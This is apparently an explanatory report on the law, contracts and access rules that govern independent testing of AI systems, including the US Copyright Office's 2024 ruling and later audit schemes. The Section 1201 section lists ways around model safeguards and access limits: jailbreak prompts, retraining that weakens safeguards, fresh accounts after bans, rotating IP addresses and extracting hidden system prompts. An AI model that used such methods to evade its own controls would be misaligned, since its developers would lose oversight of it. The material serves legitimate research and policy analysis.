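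The Lipps case is a reason to test the investigators. Researchers could give detectives invented case files containing evidence that clears the suspect, such as a bank record from another state. They would tell a random half of the detectives that face recognition had identified her, and the other half that an anonymous caller had. If the first group requested a warrant more often, that would suggest that detectives trust a match more than an equally unproven tip.

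## The law, contracts and access that researchers depend on

To run that role-play test on a companion chatbot, a tester has to open an account and accept the company's terms. If the terms forbid users to draw out messages about self-harm, her test breaks a contract. In the United States, she may also have to consider two federal laws, one against hacking and one against bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. The company can also stop her by closing her account, without relying on either law.

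### Terms of service and closed accounts

Reid Southen, a film artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund. The company also added to its terms a threat of "legal action" against users who try to infringe others' copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered whether AI researchers need an exemption from copyright law. It cites this case as evidence that account controls hinder research, although Southen did complete his work.

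Bans also affect which systems researchers test. Gelei Deng and colleagues, who studied prompts that get chatbots to break their own rules, tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard without reporting any trouble. But Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts on its chatbot Ernie, so they ran only a small experiment on it. Longpre and colleagues found that outside safety research concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, because a company can't cut off access to a model that runs on the researcher's own computer. A company that closes accounts may therefore have fewer published failures than a more tolerant rival, even if its product is worse.

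A company can also obstruct a study without banning anyone. Academic researchers told the Copyright Office that companies had limited how much usage researchers could buy, changed models during a test without telling them, and withdrawn access to the scores behind the outputs.

Breaking the terms can also lead to a lawsuit. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 an appeals court held that this probably didn't violate the federal anti-hacking law. LinkedIn still won on its contract claim, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. A tester who sends a few hundred prompts causes far less loss than a business built on copied data, so a large award against her is unlikely. But defending even a weak case can cost more than a small research group can afford.

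### The anti-hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under the Act if a violation costs them at least $5,000 in a year. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, a researcher who gave a job site a false name could be committing a federal crime.

Christian Sandvig and other researchers sued over this in 2016. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms treated people differently by race or sex, but the sites' terms prohibited false accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. He dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. He didn't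 decide whether the Constitution protects such research, and his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act for the whole country a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. The test is whether a part of the computer is open or closed to the user. The justices did not decide whether a written rule can close it or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

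After these rulings, a tester who sends CVs to a chatbot through her own account faces fairly little legal risk. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry took a greater risk when they guessed the password to McDonald's hiring website and opened other applicants' records. People who do this have to rely on the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers.

That policy binds only federal prosecutors and covers only security flaws, and a later administration can withdraw it without Congress. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne asked the Department how the policy applied to AI and wrote its own framework when no further guidance came. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. This gap in protection matters more to researchers who have to bypass a product's interface, for instance to recover a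 risk score it calculates but doesn't show, than to those doing ordinary bias testing. Asking a chatbot questions isn't hacking.

### The dispute over digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids bypassing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 to prevent digital piracy. Software is copyrighted, so the law can apply to someone who breaks the encryption on a product's code only to study it.

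Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Applicants must show that the statute, rather than some other obstacle, prevents a lawful use. Security researchers already have an exemption.

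#### The petition and its opponents

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". His petition contained no draft wording. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported it and proposed a broader exemption that would also cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copyright infringement, and AI systems that don't generate text or pictures. They argued that the security exemption might not protect someone who shows that a system discriminates but finds no security flaw.

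A group of academics, including Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman, joined them and replaced "alignment research" with "trustworthiness research", which they considered a more common and broader term. In August 2024, both groups were still asking for an exemption that was not limited to security or safety (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024).

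The Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of this research. Three sets of opponents filed comments: an association of app developers, the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators. They made four main arguments:

- The exemption was too broad. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so permission to break locks on AI systems could become permission to break the locks on films.
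- The researchers had not identified any digital lock that they needed to break.
- AI was new, and lawmakers should settle the question.
- The real obstacle was the companies' terms. As Steven Englund, speaking for Joint Creators, put it, "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

The first argument was a fair criticism of the proposed wording, which covered any program on a device "on which an AI system operates", including programs unrelated to AI. The wording also required permission from the owner or operator for research on someone else's computer system, even though the researchers were seeking protection because companies refused permission.

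The Register, Shira Perlmutter, therefore considered a narrower exemption. It would cover research on generative AI that a company offers as an online service, where the company has not agreed to the research.

#### Why the Register refused

Perlmutter found that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But in October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption, because the methods researchers had described probably didn't violate Section 1201 and because an exemption would not have removed the obstacles they faced.

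| Method | Why it probably doesn't violate Section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | The researcher gives the login system valid details, so she doesn't bypass it |
| Waiting longer between requests to avoid a usage limit | This complies with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it |
| Sending requests from several internet addresses | A block that leaves other ways in does not effectively control access |
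| Writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards | The system processes them like any other prompt |
| Training a model further until its safeguards weaken | Harmless extra training can weaken them too, so they are unlikely to be an effective lock |

Breaking into the login system itself could violate the law, but nobody had proposed that.

The reasoning about safeguards depends on how they work. Unlike a password system, which refuses everyone who lacks the password, a safeguard will let through an almost endless variety of prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test in which one filter, given 200 requests, blocked 97% to 99% of the harmful ones and 2% to 5% of the helpful ones. Such a filter estimates whether a request is acceptable, and anyone can get past it by accident.

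On the second reason, Perlmutter pointed out that companies could still close accounts if she granted the exemption. Midjourney had banned Southen without bringing a Section 1201 claim, and Deng and colleagues had not said that the law deterred them. She also worried that an exemption would imply that researchers it didn't cover were breaking the law, when they probably weren't.

#### NTIA's disagreement

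NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and usage limits, but not about every prompt that gets past a safeguard. It considered it a violation for a researcher to use prompts to extract a system prompt that the developer had trained the model not to reveal. This matters to outside testers because Lin and colleagues found that system prompts can contain instructions that work against users.

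NTIA also gave weight to academics who said that Section 1201 discouraged their research, and noted that the penalties for breaking a user agreement may be lighter than the law's. Perlmutter replied that nobody had named a project that a researcher had dropped because of the law. Her demand for examples is hard for researchers to meet, since a study abandoned out of fear rarely leaves a record. But the exemption's supporters had two rounds of comments and a hearing to produce one. She was also right that an exemption would not have restored Southen's accounts.

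NTIA had asked the Office, if it refused, to state explicitly which methods the law does not cover, and Perlmutter largely did. NTIA also asked her to interpret the security exemption as covering some research into biased outputs. She declined, partly because that exemption requires researchers to have acquired the device lawfully or to have the operator's permission, so it would have helped little with online services.

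The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendation to refuse the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 28 October. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360 reports that she told reporters NTIA tends to consider policy, while the Office considers what Section 1201 authorises it to do.

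#### What researchers gained

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy told AI testers that they had "cause to celebrate" because a company that threatens them under Section 1201 for using these methods may have no case. One of the two writers, Harley Geiger, had represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceeding, so he had some interest in presenting the result as a success. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* is more restrained. It says the ruling reduced the legal risk but did not give researchers the full protection they had asked for.

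The more restrained reading is better. A court doesn't have to follow the Register's interpretation, which she repeatedly tied to the limited evidence before her. Her interpretation also covers only online services, so a researcher who breaks the encryption on a talking toy to check its instructions for bias, rather than for security flaws, could still be violating Section 1201.

The next chance to change this is the 2027 cycle. The U.S. Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, according to its overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The overview does not list the classes or say whether they include AI research. The notice of 28 October 2026 lists them.

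The security exemption looks likely to be renewed. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Specter (2026) asked the Copyright Office to keep it. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. Renewed exemptions would last until October 2030.

### Promises from companies

A company can remove much of the risk by promising not to punish good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises in March 2024. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for disclosing flaws, and under a technical safe harbor, it would not close their accounts. Hundreds of researchers, journalists and lawyers signed an open letter supporting the idea.

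The second promise is harder to keep, because someone planning an attack can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted organisations decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Outside vetting would prevent a company from favouring friendly researchers, but it could exclude a freelance journalist with no institutional affiliation. Anyone could use an appeal, but only after a ban had interrupted their study.

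HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which the company introduced in January 2026, is a standard text for other companies to adopt. A company that adopts it makes three promises about good-faith research on its own systems:

1. It will set aside, on a limited basis, any terms that would interfere with the research.
2. It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections.
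3. If someone else sues, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, if the researcher asks.

The statement covers research into a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include biased answers. It may not cover withholding findings until someone pays or copying an AI system to build a competing product.

The protection has several gaps. The statement doesn't expressly promise to keep accounts open, although a company that has set aside its terms would have little reason to close one. It covers research that testers report to the company while the programme is active, so someone who goes straight to a newspaper may lose protection. It also requires testers to use the findings primarily for the security or safety of the system or "those who use such AI system". A company could argue that this excludes a study done for job applicants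 rejected by a hiring tool, because the employer is the one who uses the tool. Testers should ask for written confirmation first, as the statement encourages in doubtful cases.

The statement binds only the companies that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control. Suppose a hospital adopts it and runs a chatbot on another company's model. The hospital can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't stop the model's developer from suing her or closing her account. Companies that adopt the statement can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so a tester can check for one before she starts.

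OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control over outside research, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's policy defines good-faith research as testing done only to find a reportable vulnerability. Testing whether Claude gives worse advice to women may not meet that definition, even if it harms nobody.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union gives some researchers a legal right to data, which no US safe harbor does. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

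Researchers can use it in two ways. They can ask for data already public on the platform, such as posts and the number of people who saw them. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They must study risks to society in the EU or ways to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge. Detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025.

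The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. In the United States, a company can usually refuse a research proposal it dislikes.

These rules are less useful for testing AI. They apply to a chatbot only if it is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X, or if the Commission designates it separately. Article 40 gives researchers access to a service's data, but no right to send the service thousands of test prompts. A researcher could use it to count the sexualised images that Grok posted on X, but not to run a paired test of a hiring tool.

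Companies don't always comply. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data and its procedures obstructed their access.

### X's lawsuit and OpenAI's dismissals

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later tested ChatGPT with teenage personas. The Center had published reports on hate speech on X after Elon Musk bought the company. X accused the Center of collecting posts in breach of X's terms and of using another organisation's login to get data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X said the Center had used the data selectively to drive away advertisers, and claimed to have lost tens of millions of dollars. The Center said X was trying to silence criticism.

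In March 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X had not sued for defamation, so it did not have to prove that the Center's reports were false. The losses it claimed came from advertisers' reactions to the reports, not from the collection of posts, and the judge would not let X recover them through a contract claim. The ruling helps researchers because it separates harm caused by collecting data from embarrassment caused by publishing it. But the Center spent eight months defending itself before the dismissal, and X appealed.

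Companies can also describe testing as hacking. The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI responded in 2024 that someone had been paid to hack its products to produce them. The U.S. Copyright Office found the accusation too vague to show that OpenAI was relying on Section 1201, but researchers without a newspaper's legal resources might still find it intimidating.

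Independent testers also depend on a developer's staff, who can explain how a system works and what to look for. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

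The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened without seeing the messages and the policies. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stating in advance what its staff may tell an evaluator.

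### Whether the restrictions are justified

Companies say restrictions prevent misuse. When GAO's investigators asked chatbots for help planning an attack, their prompts would have looked the same as a real attacker's, so a company that never closed accounts for such requests would be protecting dangerous people. This risk justifies checking who is asking before allowing research on dangerous material, but not stopping a tester who submits the same CV under two names, because nobody can use the result to hurt anyone.

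Perlmutter said she would have to consider the cost of running the models, and whether companies could still offer free or cheap services, before letting researchers bypass controls on other people's servers. That is a good reason to limit automated testing through free accounts, but not to refuse a researcher who pays the normal price.

Privacy is a strong reason to protect users' conversations, but it hardly justifies blocking tests that use only the tester's own accounts. Companies can also misuse privacy as a reason to block research. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it had to protect people's privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions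 for good-faith research in the public interest. When researchers need private records, the organization that holds them can run the analysis and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model.

Trade secrets can justify withholding a model's internals or training data, but not forbidding tests of its outputs, which the company already shows to every customer. An evaluator who needs internal information to find the cause of a bias can sign a confidentiality agreement, but the company shouldn't be able to use the agreement to remove an unfavourable finding from her report.

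Some companies also want to protect their reputations. When the Copyright Office considered renewing an exemption for repairing consumer devices, the company Author Services objected that bypassing locks would weaken manufacturers' control over "both their reputation and their software". NTIA replied that Section 1201 does not exist to protect a manufacturer's reputation, and that people often seek exemptions in order to criticise. The same answer applies to a company's terms. A rule against publishing test results without permission does not stop attackers, because they don't plan to publish.

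## What happened after findings were published

A company that cares about its reputation has a reason to fix its product when researchers publish the product's failures and name the company. It is hard to test whether publicity leads to fixes, because software tends to improve anyway. The best evidence comes from the companies named in Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph.

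### The retest of face-classification software

The auditors warned the companies before publishing, as security researchers do. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They published it with the names in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its software, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190.

Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions that August (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows how often each product got a person's gender wrong.

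| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

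All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. None became less accurate on lighter-skinned men, whom each of the five products misclassified at most 0.5% of the time.

This is the closest thing to a controlled test of publicity's effect because it has a comparison group, Amazon and Kairos. If face software had improved generally between 2017 and 2018, their products should have improved too. Yet Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to the initial rates for IBM and Face++.

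The comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved a lot from an even worse position. The researchers also chose the companies instead of assigning them to groups at random. Kairos was exposed to some of the publicity too, since its chief executive responded publicly to the first audit. The result is good evidence that naming companies helps, but it is a poor guide to how much, because it covers only five companies and IBM ended up not far ahead of Kairos.

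#### Repair or tuning to the test

A company could have lowered its error rate by training its software on a wider range of faces, which would help most users, or by making it better at official portraits of politicians, which the test used. Because the retest used the same photographs, both approaches would have produced the same improvement in test results.

The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, which makes it less likely that a company simply trained its system on them. But their paper explained how to assemble the set, and IBM built its own version. Microsoft said it had changed its training data, which suggests a real fix, although outsiders could not inspect the data. A retest with new faces, photographed in ordinary settings, would have shown whether the improvement extended beyond the test.

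Even if gender classification was really fixed, the improvement might not have carried over to identifying people. In 2019 NIST still found large differences between groups in false match rates.

### Amazon's objections

Raji and Buolamwini's retest covered Amazon's Rekognition. Matt Wood of Amazon's cloud computing division called the retest "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that they had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, while the news coverage concerned facial recognition, which identifies a person.

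*Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy institute ITIF, correctly made the same distinction. The retest doesn't show how often a police search returned the wrong person. But Raji and Buolamwini had not claimed that it did, as other researchers pointed out in an open letter reported by DevClass. Amazon's own documentation had not always been clear about its products. BuzzFeed News reports that the company rewrote parts of it after journalists asked how recognising celebrities differed from ordinary face recognition.

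Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores an answer. Amazon recommended 99% for police. The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, against 17.0% in the retest, because it counted only answers above 99% confidence. Such a threshold can also hide a problem, since the software may be uncertain about far more women than men. A tester who uses one should report how many people from each group it excludes.

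Police did not necessarily follow Amazon's advice. A sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later said it used matches only as leads. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* notes that instructions Amazon and the county published in 2017 set the threshold at 85%.

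Finally, Wood said the researchers had used an outdated version. Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the retest. It then tested the new version on 12,000 images, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. That may well be true of the new version, but it doesn't contradict the August result. Amazon also did not publish separate figures for the women in each group, and darker-skinned women were the group the old version had failed on. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new version.

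Metz and Singer report in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 AI researchers, including a recent winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police. Amazon stopped in June 2020, at first for a year. IBM left the market that month, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. The audits had given critics evidence to cite, but nationwide protests over racial injustice explain the timing better than the research does, because the companies acted during the protests and nearly two years after the retest.

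### Other findings and their results

Researchers can take most of the credit for a fix when one party is responsible for the flaw and can easily correct it. In June 2025, the password that exposed McDonald's job applications stopped working within two hours of Carroll and Curry's report, almost certainly because of it.

The Swedish benefit agency took longer to suspend its model. It did so only after the data protection authority opened an inquiry in June 2025, seven months after journalists published their analysis. That analysis did much to prompt the inquiry. Amsterdam, by contrast, shelved its welfare model in November 2023 because of the city's own pilot, before the journalists studying the model had published.

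A regulator may also rely on research done for another purpose. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 case against Workado, for example, relied mainly on results published by the students who had built the company's text detector. Their figures probably would not have affected Workado's advertising if the Commission had lacked the power to issue an order.

Chicago and New York made opposite decisions after similar findings about gunshot detection. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that few ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a gun crime, but the city switched the system off only in September 2024, under a new mayor who had campaigned on ending the contract. New York's comptroller published a similar finding in June 2024, but the city renewed its contract that December because the police still wanted the system and the comptroller had no power to cancel it.

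These cases can't show how often research leads to a correction, because companies and journalists tend to publicise successes, and there is little to report when everyone ignores a finding.

### How a flaw reaches someone who can fix it

A tester who finds a flaw has to work out who can correct it, get their attention, and describe the flaw well enough for them to reproduce it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many AI researchers didn't know the reporting systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports.

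Three of the four company forms in the survey accept only reports of vulnerabilities, a term from computer security. A researcher who finds that a model suggests lower salaries for women may therefore have no obvious place to report it. Forms also tend to ask only for the model's name, but the developer needs to know the version and whether the tester used a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

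Security reporting works best when one company owns the faulty product. The researcher tells that company privately, it releases a fix, and then everyone can read about the flaw. A flaw that affects many models at once causes several problems for this arrangement:

- The researcher has to contact every developer separately, because there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.
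- If one developer publishes the flaw when its own fix is ready, it exposes the others.
- Retraining a model may only make the failure rarer, so there may be no clear date on which the flaw is fixed and safe to publish.
- Other companies build products on the same models, and they may need to act too.

Security organisations have experience with flaws that affect many companies. CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, handles such flaws in software and has begun to handle them in AI systems.

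In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting this approach to AI. Testers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would accept reports of any kind of flaw and protect the people who sent them. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives an example in which Meta could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

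FLARE-AI is a working version of part of this scheme. Testers first state on its form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form directs the tester to the proper authorities. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case, six of which are compulsory. The system then suggests recipients and can send one report to many developers, security agencies and incident databases. The tester decides who gets the report, and the system doesn't keep a copy.

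The reporting system that Longpre and colleagues propose would save testers a lot of repeated work. It would also give developers less excuse for not knowing about a flaw, but couldn't make them fix it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend going further by collecting reports of harm after a model's release and giving existing regulators a clear way to act on them.

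### New York City's hiring audits

A government can require an audit instead of waiting for a volunteer to test a product. New York City's Local Law 144 does this for software that employers use in hiring and promotion. DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, states in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

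The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits and found 116 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although according to an industry report more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

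This doesn't mean that 96% of them were breaking the law. Some may not hire in New York, and some may use software that tracks applicants without scoring them. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist" a decision, which under the city's rules means that the tool's output is the only factor, the most important factor, or one that overrides the others. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or has decided that it isn't covered, a situation researchers call "null compliance".

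The published audits also reveal less than they seem to, partly because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, giving a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 70 of them. If half of those 200 were men and the tool selected 60 of the men but only 10 of the women, the true ratio would be

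(190 ÷ 500) ÷ (260 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.73,

which fails the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change the result in this way. For tools that give scores, the law compares how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a much larger gap among the people it actually chooses.

The New York state comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

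DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve its enforcement. The city now has more capacity to do so. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the enforcement agency has a larger budget, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission.

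The city's record with its own software is a reason for caution. In February 2023 the comptroller found that New York lacked "an effective AI governance framework" for the tools its agencies use, as City & State reported. More than three years later, a follow-up audit found that the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

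### Audits with inside access

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They could inspect models and training records, and interview staff. Their conclusions would expire when the system changed enough to make them unreliable.

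The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more internal access and less trust in the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

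| | Uninvited outside test | New York hiring audit | Proposed frontier audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to examine | The tester | The law | The auditor, within agreed standards |
| Evidence | Usually outputs only | Selection rates or scores by group | Models, records and staff |
| Who publishes | The tester | The employer, as a summary | The auditor and company, possibly with redactions |

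Inside access lets auditors find causes and check claims that outsiders have to take on trust. But developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information. An auditor who needs next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks her to be.

The proposal's safeguards include standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures are sensible, but the hardest problem is who pays, and the proposal leaves alternatives to payment by the audited company for further work. Some of its writers also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and could gain from a larger market for audits.

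A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditor, charging the company a fee, and requiring publication of every significant finding. In 2018 an auditor with access to IBM's training data could have checked whether the company had repaired its software or tuned it to the test, which Raji and Buolamwini could not do. Uninvited testing would still be necessary, because auditors can miss problems nobody has told them to look for. The idea of testing darker-skinned women separately came from outsiders working without a contract.
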